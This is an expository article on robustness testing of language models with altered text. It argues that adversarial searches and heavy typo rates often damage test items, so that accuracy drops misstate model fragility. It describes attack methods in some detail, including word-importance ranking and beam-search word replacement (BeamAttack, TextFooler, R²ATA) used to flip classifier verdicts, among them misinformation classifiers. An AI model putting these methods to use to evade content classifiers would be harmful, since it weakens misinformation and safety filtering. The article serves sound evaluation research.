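# Telling model fragility from damaged input when robustness is tested with altered text

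## What a perturbation test assumes and why a failure can mean two things

A perturbation test measures how well a language model copes with altered text. The tester takes questions with known answers, makes a change to each one (a *perturbation*), such as a typo or a replaced word, and counts how often the model now answers incorrectly. Benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers compare models, consist mostly of clean prose, but users mistype, misspell and rephrase. *perturber* (2026), a paper on a software tool that applies 68 perturbations in 11 families, cites 2026 work by Romanou and colleagues in which perturbations lowered accuracy by up to 12% and a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

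A drop in accuracy on altered questions may reflect damage to the questions rather than a weakness in the model. If an edit removed information needed to answer a question, no reader could have answered it, and the failure shows nothing about the model.

### How such a test runs

A benchmark might contain the arithmetic question "A clinic gives 3 doses a week. How many doses does it give in 4 weeks?", with 12 in the answer key. The tester first gives the model the original question and scores its reply. A script then alters the text, for example by changing "doses" to "dosse", and the tester gives the same model the altered question and scores its reply against the same key. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write a new answer, so a script can turn almost any existing benchmark into a robustness test.

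The two scores of one item form a *matched pair*. Let $Y_i$ be the score on the original item $i$ (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and $Y'_i$ the score on its perturbed version. The average change over $N$ items is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(Y'_i - Y_i\right)$$

so a $\Delta$ of −0.05 means that accuracy fell by 5 percentage points. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, used this measure on five open models and six benchmarks, with edits that imitate typing slips and the output of dictation software. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems much like the clinic question, hitting a neighbouring key cost the models 4.2 points on average, and doubling a letter cost 0.6. For the typing slips, their script left numerals alone so that the old answers would stay valid. That is a sensible precaution, though a rule about numerals does nothing for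 words like "twice" or "week".

Researchers usually sort perturbations by the size of the unit they change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (Moradi and Samwald, 2021) gives the character-level example "Who is the Prime Monister of Canada?" and a word-level example that replaces "precious stone" with "valued rock" in a question about a form of pure carbon.

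Sentence-level edits rephrase the text or add to it. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added an invented sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean and his jersey number to the end of a paragraph about the Super Bowl. The model had correctly answered "John Elway" when asked which quarterback had played in an earlier Super Bowl at age 38. With the added sentence, it answered "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen models, such sentences lowered the average score from 75 to 36 on a scale that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

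### The assumption behind the old answer key

A perturbed item is *valid* if the original answer is still correct and a reader could still work it out from the altered text. Otherwise the item is *damaged*, and it isn't safe to score responses to it against the original answer key.

The clinic question shows how little separates the two. If the script changes "doses" to "dosse", the answer is still 12, and hardly any reader would have trouble. If it instead garbles a different word, so that the clinic gives "3 doses a wxqk", the answer is 12 if the rate is weekly and 84 if it is daily. A reader might infer "week" from the surviving w and k and the later "4 weeks", but anyone who answers 12 is now guessing a rate that the original stated. If the script replaces "3" with "8", the sentence is still clear but the right answer becomes 32, and a model that gives it is marked wrong against the old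 key.

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that a perturbation indicates a weakness only if it does not legitimately change the expected output, a condition they say earlier evaluations largely ignored. In their example, an edit changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". A faithful translation of the new sentence will differ greatly from the old reference translation, and a careless tester would count that difference as a successful attack.

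Other researchers tie the condition to human judgment. Jia and Liang require that a person would still judge the answer key correct. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also uses human perception as the standard, and its example of an invalid edit is one that changes the sentiment of a positive text. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) includes a meaning-preserving item in the test only if it keeps the original numbers and answer and passes a validity check.

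Some ordinary edits break the assumption far more often than others. Moradi and Samwald showed 20 people perturbed texts next to their originals. For character edits, repeated words and changed verb forms, the participants judged 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. That figure is probably too high, since a reader who can see the original knows what a garbled word used to be. For deleted words, synonyms, negations and shuffled word order, only 39% of the texts still made sense and fitted the old label; 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense. A tester who applied these edits without checking the results and kept the old labels would have scored about six items in ten against a label that no longer fitted the text.

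Moradi and Samwald did this for only some of their perturbations. For deletions, negations and synonyms, they corrected labels and discarded unusable items by hand, which took about a minute per item. They did not filter items with shuffled word order, even though shuffling was in the risky group in their own user study. One of their models, BERT, fell from 90.4 to 74.5 on a question-sorting task when they shuffled the words. Some of that drop may well be a real weakness of BERT, but the two scores alone don't show how much.

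### Tests that expect a new answer

A test can change the meaning of a text, provided that the tester also changes the answer key. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a broad benchmark project, separated tests of *invariance*, where an edit preserves the meaning and the model's answer should stay the same, from tests of *equivariance*, where an edit changes the correct answer and the model's answer should change with it.

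HELM tested invariance with mild edits, such as capitalization and common misspellings, and kept the original answers. Equivariance was harder to test because the researchers knew of no general method for changing a question's meaning and also supplying the new answer. They therefore used contrast sets, which are altered items prepared by a dataset's own creators, for yes/no questions and film reviews.

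The clinic question with "8" for "3" is a decent equivariance item, but its answer key is wrong. The "wxqk" version fits neither kind of test. A good reply to it would point out that the rate is unclear, and a tester could choose to reward that. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* includes a separate family of questions that are added only after a check confirms that they are unanswerable.

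Pooling the two kinds of test gives numbers that are hard to interpret. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how far a model's scores moved when an edit changed the attribute under test, then divided that by how far they moved under edits to format and wording. A high ratio makes sense on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, because flipping the meaning should reverse the answer. But on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, a fair model should behave the same when the social group in the question changes, so fairness lowers its ratio. As Li and colleagues point out, a low ratio on BBQ could equally come from a fair model or a broken benchmark, and repairing the scorer doesn't settle which.

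### Four cases

An item is either valid or damaged, and the scorer marks the model's answer right or wrong. In the table, "right" means the answer matches the old key, which is 12 for the clinic question.

| | Scored right (answer: 12) | Scored wrong (any other answer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid item** ("dosse" for "doses") | The model coped with the edit: evidence of robustness | The model failed where a reader would succeed: evidence of fragility, if it had answered the original correctly |
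| **Damaged item** ("wxqk" for "week", or "8" for "3") | A guess, a memorized answer or an unnoticed change: no evidence of robustness | Possibly a correct reading (32) or a defensible one (84), possibly a real mistake: no evidence of fragility |

*Fragility* is a model's tendency to fail on altered items that are still valid, when it answers the originals correctly. Both cells on the right count as zero in the total, so the score doesn't distinguish fragility from damaged input. The score drops by the same amount whether a model fails to multiply 3 by 4 because "doses" has a typo or correctly multiplies 8 by 4 because the alteration changed the 3 to an 8.

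Even the results in the top row need careful interpretation. A single failure on a valid item is weak evidence of fragility, because models don't always give the same answer to the same input. When Hu and colleagues scored the same unedited items twice, 7.5% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. A success on a valid item counts only if the edit reached the model. Li and colleagues found that one of their perturbations, a change to the labels of the answer options, was missing from the prompts their revised scorer used for two benchmarks. The model saw the original text every time, so it would have appeared stable.

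The bottom left cell is easy to overlook because nothing appears to have gone wrong. A model that answers 12 to the "8 doses" version has missed the only change that mattered, but the scorer counts the answer as robust. Jia and Liang call such a model *overly stable* because it treats two different texts as if they were the same. In the "wxqk" version, the answer 12 may be a lucky guess or a sensible one.

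A model might also give the old answer from memory. If the clinic question was in its training data, a few surviving words might be enough for it to produce 12. Hu and colleagues tested a related possibility, that edits do harm mainly by stopping models from recognizing memorized questions. They repeated the test on GSM1k, a new set written in the style of GSM8K, and dictation-style edits still lowered scores by 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 on GSM8K. They concluded that memorization is not the main source of the harm, though it may account for some of the difference. Their result concerns the average drop on those benchmarks, and it doesn't rule out that a model answered a particular damaged item from memory.

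Some ways of scoring give a damaged item extra weight. The researchers behind *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* applied several transformations $T_1, \ldots, T_k$ to each item $x_i$ and kept only the worst result:

$$\text{Robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\, m\big(\text{model}(T_j(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $m$ is the ordinary score for one answer and $y_i$ is the correct answer. Since the original text is always among the versions, robustness can never exceed plain accuracy. Suppose a tester scored the clinic question this way with three versions: the original, "dosse" and "8 doses". A model that reads all three correctly will answer 12, 12 and 32. If the answer key keeps 12 for all three, the scores are 1, 1 and 0, so the minimum is 0 even though the model answered every version correctly. This was presumably rare in HELM, because its edits were mild, but an automated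 search that keeps trying edits until the model fails makes the problem worse.

### Why text differs from images

Adversarial testing began with images, where keeping the old label is much safer. A digital picture is a grid of numbers, and a tester can change every number slightly. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, explains that the size of the change is fairly easy to measure as a distance between the original and altered grids. If that distance is small enough, nobody can see a difference. The altered picture still shows whatever the original showed, so if the model's answer changes, the error is in the model.

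Edits to text can't be made arbitrarily small, because there is nothing partway between "3" and "8" that a reader would still take for a 3. Michel and colleagues note that people generally notice a change to even one character, and that text has no standard measure of distance like the ones for images. A noticeable edit does little harm by itself, since an obvious typo can still be readable, but the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on the correct answer. Changing "doses" to "dosse" alters the characters in two positions and leaves the answer alone, while changing "3" to "8" alters only one and moves the answer from 12 to 32. A tester can cap the number of edits, but any cap that allows even one edit would allow changing "3" to "8".

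Jia and Liang thought that most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they avoided paraphrase and added a sentence that left the original answer correct. Testers who edit the question itself have to check which words they are changing. A question's *key words* are the ones its correct answer depends on. In the clinic question, these are the two numbers and the two mentions of weeks. A script could make "clinic" unrecognizable and the answer would still be 12.

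## How damaged key words distort a robustness score

A question can still be answerable after losing many of its words. When Hu and colleagues deleted every second function word (articles and prepositions) from their test questions, accuracy fell by only 0.2% in relative terms. A reader can tell from the grammar where a missing "the" belongs, but grammar doesn't help recover the number of doses in the clinic question, where nothing else makes 3 a week more likely than 8.

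*Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) notes that adding the word "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence. It adds that an attack would be trivial to write if it were allowed to change the correct answer. For example, it could replace "amazing" with "awful" in a review, or change the date in a passage when the question asks for the year.

### Which losses a reader can repair

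A reader repairs a damaged word from its surviving letters and the words around it. Both usually help with a misspelt common noun. For example, "dosse" is nearly "doses", and the clinic question uses "doses" again a few words later. They often don't help with a name or a unit. If a typo turns "Hansen" into "Hanson", the result is also a real surname, and if "5 mg" loses its m, the dose is a thousand times larger but the sentence still looks normal.

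The effect of an edit depends largely on whether it produces a non-word or another real word. If a typo turns "not" into "nto" in "The tablets are not safe for children", the reader sees that something is wrong and will almost certainly recover the word. If it turns "not" into "now", the sentence is fluent but means the opposite, and the reader has no reason to suspect an error. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, accept misspellings as meaning-preserving only if human readers can correct them, which readers can't do when they don't notice the error.

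Replacing a word with another real word does little harm when the replacement plainly doesn't fit. Hu and colleagues also swapped words for others that sound the same, so that one question mentioned "2 pads of paper a weak". Readers can tell that "weak" should be "week", and the models' performance fell by only 0.4% in relative terms. The test was mild, with at most three swaps per question, and it excluded number words, presumably because swapping "for" and "four" could have changed the numbers in a question.

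Numerals are the worst case because a typo in one never looks like a misspelling. Most typos in "week" produce a non-word, but any string of digits is a number.

### How damaged items enter the score

Let $q$ be the share of perturbed items that are damaged. The drop that a tester observes is then a weighted average:

$$\text{observed drop} = (1-q)\times\text{drop on valid items} + q\times\text{drop on damaged items}$$

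Only the drop on valid items, those a reader can still answer, measures fragility. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly in their original form, and the edits damage 100 of them. The model then fails on 5% of the 900 valid items (45 failures) and 60% of the 100 damaged ones (60 failures). The observed drop is 10.5 percentage points, about twice the 5-point drop on valid items. With estimates of $q$ and of the drop on damaged items, a tester can also correct a score by solving the formula for the drop on valid items.

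How much a model's score drops on damaged items depends on the kind of damage. A careful model can lose more than a careless one on items like the "8 doses" question, where only the outdated answer earns credit, and with enough of these items the careless model could rank higher. When an edit makes the text unreadable, both models can only guess, so each would get about half the answers right on a yes/no task.

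In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, a language model compressed each question into terse textbook style, as some dictation software does, and accuracy fell by 24.1% in relative terms. They then recomputed the result using only the 73% of questions that a *judge model*, a language model that compares the two versions, accepted as having the same meaning. The loss shrank to 14.9%, so more than a third of the apparent loss depended on questions whose meaning may have changed. The judge was a small model and will have wrongly accepted some questions and wrongly rejected others.

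Several things make $q$ large. The number of edits matters because each one is another chance to hit a key word. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, put this into a formula. If a single word substitution preserves the meaning with probability $v$, and a share $p(i)$ of attacks changes $i$ words, then

$$P(\text{all substitutions preserve meaning}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,v^{\,i}$$

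In one study, crowd workers rated 100 substitutions in context from each of four attacks on the language model BERT. Even for the best attack, only 24% of substitutions were rated "somewhat agree" or higher on whether the meaning survived. At that rate, an attack that changes two words keeps the meaning about 6% of the time, and one that changes three words about 1%. Across the four attacks, an estimated 96 to 99% of successful attacks failed to preserve the meaning.

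That estimate treats substitutions as independent. Hauser and colleagues admit this is untrue, but argue that the error makes the attacks look better than they are. More importantly, the estimate doesn't measure $q$, because a review can lose the exact sense of one word and still be plainly negative. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, tested the labels directly by having workers rate the sentiment or toxicity of 5,581 texts. The original label survived in 61.1 to 73.9% of cases, depending on the attack, which at face value puts $q$ between about 26 and 39%. Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since Xu and colleagues' raters matched the original label on only 86% of unaltered reviews.

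A bad substitution is more likely to obscure the verdict in a short text than in a long one. The writer of a long film review usually gives the verdict several times, so plenty of evidence remains after one bad substitution, whereas a one-line review may express its verdict in a single word.

### Why adversarial search makes the problem worse

In an *adversarial search*, a script tries many perturbations of the same item and keeps one that makes the model fail. The *attack success rate* is the share of correctly answered items for which the script finds such a perturbation.

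Many searches begin by ranking the words of the text. The script hides one word at a time and records how far the model's score for the correct answer falls. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, define the importance of word $w_i$ in a text $S$ as

$$I_{w_i} = o_y(S) - o_y(S \setminus w_i)$$

where $o_y$ is the model's raw score for the correct answer $y$, and $S \setminus w_i$ is the text with that word masked. The script then works down the ranking and tries replacements for each word until the model's answer changes. TextFooler, the attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), draws its replacements from words of similar meaning. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) takes them from a *masked language model*, which is a model trained to fill in blanks.

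The ranking measures which words the model relies on. If the model has learned its task reasonably well, people will often rely on the same words. Xu and colleagues found that one of their sentiment classifiers gave extra weight to words such as "awesome" and "disappointed". An attack on that classifier would probably start with these words, and losing them would mislead a person.

Sometimes the ranking leads to a real flaw. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a classifier correctly labelled a review beginning "Skip the film" as negative, but labelled it positive when the attack changed "film" to "films". No reader would change their mind over that plural, so the failure is good evidence of fragility. But they also show TextFooler turning a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative,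 which seems reasonable given the new wording.

Even if a search chose words at random, it would still collect damaged items, because it keeps only failures and damaged items fail more often. Take the illustrative figures from before: 10% of candidate edits damage the item, and the model fails on 60% of damaged candidates and 5% of valid ones. Among the failures that the search finds, the damaged share is

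$$\frac{0.10\times 0.60}{0.10\times 0.60 + 0.90\times 0.05} = \frac{0.060}{0.060+0.045} \approx 57\%$$

So a tester who looks only at the failures would find that more than half are damaged, although nine in ten candidate edits were fine. With one random edit per item, $q$ would stay at 10%. If a search continues until nearly every item has produced a failure, $q$ is close to 57% in the resulting set of perturbed texts.

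Damaged items make up a larger share of the failures as the model improves. If the failure rate on valid candidates falls from 5% to 1% and nothing else changes, damaged items account for 0.060 / 0.069, or 87%, of the failures. A search against a very robust model may return almost entirely damaged items.

Direct measurements of this effect are scarce, but two small studies come close. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) tuned a paraphrasing model to fool a classifier. Human raters checked some of the paraphrases and found that all of them kept the correct label before the tuning, but only 59% did afterwards. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of sentences before and after a synonym swap. Their judgment stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences, but for only 71% of the altered sentences, which a search had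 selected because the swap fooled the model on them.

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits on meaning and grammar to match what people would accept, and the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Damaged text probably accounts for a good part of the original success rate, but not for the whole drop, because strict limits also reject some harmless edits.

Search doesn't always do this much harm. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reported that people were only 2% less accurate at labelling IMDB film reviews after an attack, and TextFooler's creators reported 92% agreement between the labels people gave to original and attacked film reviews. Xu and colleagues found much more damage in restaurant reviews of at most 50 words. After a strong attack with a method called HotFlip, raters judged that 57% of the reviews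 kept their original sentiment and 27% had the opposite one. The researchers concluded that such attacks "cheat" by flipping the sentiment, but they had only 50 texts per method and strength, and a weaker HotFlip attack had, oddly, done more damage.

### The BeamAttack entry

Fazla and colleagues extended BeamAttack, a word-replacement attack, and entered it in a 2024 competition. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Six teams had to alter texts so that misinformation classifiers changed their verdicts while the meaning stayed the same. The competition used five kinds of text and three target models, one of which the organisers had *adversarially trained* by including texts from an earlier attack in its training data.

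The automatic score for each altered text was the product of three numbers: whether the verdict changed (1 or 0), a software estimate of how similar the meaning was, and a measure of how similar the spelling was. BeamAttack averaged 0.71 and came second to an entry that scored 0.75.

The attack ranks words by importance, masks one, and uses a masked language model to find words that would fit the gap. It can also delete the word. At each step it keeps a fixed number of partly altered texts, called the *beam*, choosing those that have pushed the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. It uses similarity of meaning only at the end, to choose among versions that have already fooled the classifier.

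The organisers then had people check 100 successful samples from each team. The samples came from the fact-checking task, in which a classifier decides whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim, and from attacks on the adversarially trained model. Fazla and colleagues report that 96% of their samples targeted that model. Two raters saw each pair of texts with the differences highlighted, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

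The raters judged that 7% of BeamAttack's samples preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. BeamAttack came last. The table gives the results for all six teams on this task and model.

| Main type of edit (team) | Verdicts changed | Automatic meaning score | Meaning preserved, according to raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters (SINAI) | 50% | 0.89 | 99% |
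| Look-alike characters and replaced words (MMU_NLP) | 68% | 0.78 | 96% |
| Look-alike characters and split words (TurQUaz) | 100% | 0.75 | 62% |
| Replaced words (Palöri) | 100% | 0.68 | 14% |
| Replaced words, several attacks in turn (OpenFact) | 100% | 0.82 | 11% |
| Replaced or deleted words (BeamAttack) | 100% | 0.84 | 7% |

The automatic meaning score ranked BeamAttack second of the six on the same task where people ranked it last. The two teams with modest success rates had preserved the meaning of nearly all their texts, mostly by replacing letters with lookalike symbols. Those edits can confuse a classifier without making the text harder for a person to understand.

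Fazla and colleagues attribute most of the changed meanings to the masked language model. It proposes words that fit the surrounding sentence without considering the word being replaced, so it can suggest an antonym as readily as a synonym. They suspect that deletions produced much of the nonsense. Replacements also produced some, as when "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The search favoured whichever candidate changed the classifier's output most, whether or not it made sense. Across 6,503 successful samples from all the tasks, it inserted the word "facts" in 559 cases and "advertisement" in 488, perhaps because the classifiers treated those words as signs of reliable or unreliable text.

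The target model's robustness also affected sample quality. For fact-checking claims aimed at BERT, the team used a beam of 10 texts with 30 replacement candidates each, or up to 300 altered versions per step. Against the adversarially trained model, they raised this to 60 texts and 80 candidates, or up to 4,800 versions. They acknowledge that robust models call for stronger settings and that these settings lower the quality of the samples. The selection arithmetic predicts this drop in quality for a model that rarely fails on valid edits.

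The 7% doesn't mean that $q$ was 93%. The raters judged meaning, and their instructions counted any changed name or year as a change of meaning, but a false claim may still be false after its year changes. Fact-checking is also an unusually hard case, which Przybyła and colleagues chose for the human check because small edits, such as changing 1990 to 1991, can alter the truth of a claim. Still, BeamAttack's 100% success rate on this task can't be taken as a measure of the classifier's fragility.

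### Whether random typos avoid the problem

A tester could reasonably skip the search and place typos at random. This lowers $q$ because the script no longer targets the important words and it keeps every result instead of only the failures. The clinic question has 16 words, four of them key words, so one randomly placed typo hits a key word a quarter of the time. If the script leaves numerals alone, that falls to one in seven, and most of those typos would be as readable as "wek".

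Hu and colleagues' typing tests suggest that the share of questions that lose needed information can be quite small. They left numerals unchanged and designed the letter edits to produce non-words. Replacing letters at random lowered the models' accuracy by 5.9% in relative terms, or by 5.3% counting only the questions the judge model accepted. They also ran one model, Qwen3-8B, on 164 arithmetic questions with and without a budget for step-by-step reasoning. Random letters lowered its accuracy by 7.3 percentage points without the budget, but the loss was too small to measure when it had one. The information needed for the answers must therefore have survived in nearly all of those questions.

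That holds only for light doses. Accuracy stayed flat until about 12% of the words contained an error, then fell, and on GSM8K it was 30 to 40 points lower once every word contained one. Three edits in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one edit in each of 50%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a reader being unable to recover a word with three edits, which would mean that $q$ had risen with the dose.

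Random typos can also produce real words. Changing one letter can turn "not" into "now" or "net", and swapping two neighbouring letters turns "casual" into "causal". A script that doesn't check its output against a dictionary will miss some of these. And if the tester makes ten random versions of each question and reports the worst result, the test becomes an adversarial search again, which tends to select damaged items.

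## Limiting how much text is changed

An *edit budget* is a limit on how much of each text a test may change. Testers use it to keep out damaged items, reasoning that the original answer will usually still be correct if the edits are few and small. A budget can cap the total number of character edits, the share of words edited, or the number of edits within one word. It can also forbid certain types of edit or any edits to certain words. Two budgets can allow the same number of edits but very different amounts of damage.

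### Counting edits

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. A computer builds it up from the distances between shorter pieces. Let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ letters of one word and the first $j$ letters of the other. If one piece is empty, the distance is the length of the other, so $D(i,0)=i$ and $D(0,j)=j$. Otherwise

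$$D(i,j)=\min\begin{cases}D(i-1,j)+1 & \text{(delete a letter)}\\ D(i,j-1)+1 & \text{(insert a letter)}\\ D(i-1,j-1)+c & \text{(keep or substitute a letter)}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two letters match and 1 if they differ. The table gives every value for "doses" (down the side) and "dosse" (along the top).

| | – | d | o | s | s | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **–** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
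| **d** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **o** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **s** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **e** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **s** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The distance, in the bottom right corner, is 2. For example, changing the "e" in "doses" to "s" and the last "s" to "e" gives "dosse". The Damerau version also counts a swap of neighbouring letters as one edit. It adds the option $D(i-2,j-2)+1$ whenever the two pieces end in the same pair of letters in opposite order. "Doses" ends in "es" and "dosse" in "se", so the corner becomes $D(3,3)+1=1$. This version suits typing errors better, since a swap is a single slip.

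Longer texts can take more edits, so testers usually set the limit as a proportion of the text's length. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) divides the edit distance by the number of characters in the original, or the number of changed words by the number of words. The clinic question has 70 characters, counting spaces and punctuation, so a budget of 5% of characters allows three edits, enough to turn "week" into "wxqk" and "3" into "8".

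### Spreading edits out or piling them up

Hu and colleagues measured what happens as the limit on edits is raised. Their test suite, HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), includes five types of edit that imitate typing slips: hitting a neighbouring key instead of the right one, hitting both keys together, swapping two letters, doubling a letter and dropping a space. A sixth type, included for comparison, replaces a letter at random. For each type of edit, a script makes a set number of edits in a set share of the words.

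They applied these edits, and eleven more that imitate dictation, to questions for five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and phi-4. Three of the six benchmarks contain school arithmetic, one contains Python programming tasks, and two are multiple-choice sets on science and popular misconceptions. With 200 questions from each benchmark (164 for programming) and five random seeds, the experiment produced about 550,000 scored replies.

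The dose-response test was smaller, covering two of the models and three of the benchmarks. Hu and colleagues raised the share of words with an error from 6% to 100%, and the number of edits in each word from one to three. The average stayed flat up to about 12% of words, which is two words of the clinic question. A test this small is weak evidence for a general rule, and the average can stay flat even when a few questions are damaged, so 12% is more useful as a starting point for a pilot than as a safe limit.

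A cap on total edit distance isn't enough, because edits do more harm when they are concentrated in fewer words. In a 100-word text, three edits in each of 20 words make 60 edits, and one edit in each of 50 words makes 50. The totals are close, but the concentrated edits did about twice as much damage.

### Why the type of edit matters

Some typos do far more harm than others, even when the same share of characters is changed. Hu and colleagues edited 15.7% of the characters, or roughly one per word. Replacing letters lowered the models' accuracy by 23.8 points, while swapping or doubling them lowered it by 2.4. Accuracy fell as edits increased within each type, but edit distance was a poor guide to how much harm one type did compared with the other.

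They explain the difference by what happens to *tokens*, the chunks of text, often whole words, that a model reads as single units. For each of 18 edits, they measured the share of the original question's tokens that survived. This share correlated with the change in accuracy at r = +0.79, where +1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The share of new tokens correlated with it at only −0.28. The terse rewriting kept 52.1% of the original tokens and lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, while the sound-alike words kept 99% and lowered it by 0.3. Without the terse rewriting, the first correlation rose to +0.82, so it doesn't depend on that one extreme case.

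But edits that destroy tokens also tend to remove information. According to the judge model, the terse rewriting may have changed the meaning of about a quarter of the questions. Among the typing errors, replacing a letter removes it from the text, while swapping or doubling keeps every letter. If a reader knows that one letter of a five-letter word has been replaced, the original could be any of 5 × 25 = 125 strings. If two neighbouring letters have been swapped, there are at most four possibilities. Most of the 125 strings aren't words, so the reader can usually work out the original, but replacing two letters raises the number of possible strings to 6,250.

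The correlation doesn't show whether broken tokens or lost information causes the harm, but broken tokens alone don't easily explain the results for swapped letters. A misspelt word usually splits into different tokens whatever the typo, so "dosse" should disrupt the tokens of "doses" about as much as "dosqe" does. If only broken tokens mattered, swaps should do nearly as much harm as replacements, but they do a tenth as much. Lost information explains this difference better, although models may also have seen many more swapped letters than random ones in training. A better test would break tokens without removing anything a person needs, for example by using look-alike letters, and would check with human readers that nothing was missing.

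A budget of "15% of characters" could describe a mild test or a severe one, depending on the type of typo. A tester who mixes several types should set a separate limit for each and report the results separately.

### Small budgets under adversarial search

*Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called R²ATA. It limits changes to between one and eight character edits per question, which sounds safe. The models tested are now old, but the paper is a clear example of a small edit budget combined with an adversarial search.

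In each round, the search finds the words that most influence the model's output. It makes a batch of candidates, each with one typo in one of those words, and keeps the candidate most likely to make the model reply that it cannot answer. It repeats this on the edited question until it reaches the edit limit. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 38.6% with one edit, 27.1% with four and 19.2% with eight. Four typos in random places lowered it only to 39.2%, so the loss from four edits chosen by the search was almost four times as large.

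To keep the questions readable, Gan and colleagues allowed only four kinds of typo: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter and an extra space. They also measured the overlap between the original and edited questions with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two texts together. It stayed above 0.8, which they took as a sign that people would probably not notice the edits. But overlap measures how much of the text is unchanged, not whether the changed part matters. Counted over whole words, the clinic question with "8" for "3" still scores 0.87, because the two versions share 13 of their 15 distinct words.

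They report no check with human readers, though some of their examples would have benefited from one. In one multiple-choice question, the reader must pick the quality an objective should not have: broad, achievable, measurable or time-bound. The first edit turns "Time-bound" into "Tie-bound". Someone who knows the usual advice on setting objectives will repair the word and choose "Broad", but others could reasonably choose "Tie-bound". In an arithmetic question about beef jerky, the edits turn one "jerky" into "jer kg", which looks like a unit of weight, though an intact "jerky" earlier in the question helps. The words that the search edited unusually often in GSM8K include "two" and "each", which are often key to a problem.

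Their best evidence that the edited questions were still answerable comes from GPT-4. On a sample of 100 GSM8K questions that the search had edited to mislead Mistral-7B, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 88% to 81% at eight edits. GPT-4 may have remembered some of the questions from training. Still, it lost about 8% of its correct answers, while Mistral-7B lost more than half, so most of Mistral-7B's loss was probably due to fragility.

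### Protected words and realistic typos

A tester can protect key words by setting the script to skip them. HIVE protects numerals, the labels of answer options, and the instructions on answer format. In programming tasks, it edits only the prose description.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, protect somewhat more of the text. Their typo generator, MulTypo, covers 12 languages and skips digits, common number words and any word that contains either, such as "money", which contains "one". The English list of protected words has no negations, units or fractions. In the paper's opening puzzle, a girl places "a quarter" of 1,000 pieces and her mother places "a third" of the rest. The answer depends on both fractions, but neither is on the list.

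Extending the list of protected words takes little effort. For arithmetic, it could include fractions, "twice", units, comparisons such as "at least", and negations; for questions about people or places, it should include names. Protection makes a test less realistic, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, since people mistype numbers too. A tester who protects every key word learns only how a model handles typos in the other words, but the original answer key still applies. A compromise is to leave numerals unchanged and allow only doubled letters in other key words, because "weeek" still contains every letter of "week".

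MulTypo imitates how people type. Longer words are more likely to receive a typo, the first letter of a word never changes, and errors fall mostly towards the end of the word. A replacement letter comes from the key to the left or right, and swaps happen only between letters that a touch typist hits with different hands. The tester sets the typo rate, the number of typos divided by the number of words. At a rate of 70%, the clinic question would receive 11 typos. The script skips numerals and one-letter words, so those 11 would fall among 12 eligible words, and some words could receive more than one.

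Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from three families at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. Accuracy fell as the rate rose, most steeply in arithmetic. At the 70% rate, the Qwen models' accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, dropped from about 40% to about 27%. Their accuracy barely changed at the 10% rate on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Larger models generally lost less. The small Gemma models lost 9.9% of their average score at a 10% rate and the large ones 3.7%, although size made no consistent difference among the Qwen models. Additional training to follow instructions raised scores but did not make the models more robust.

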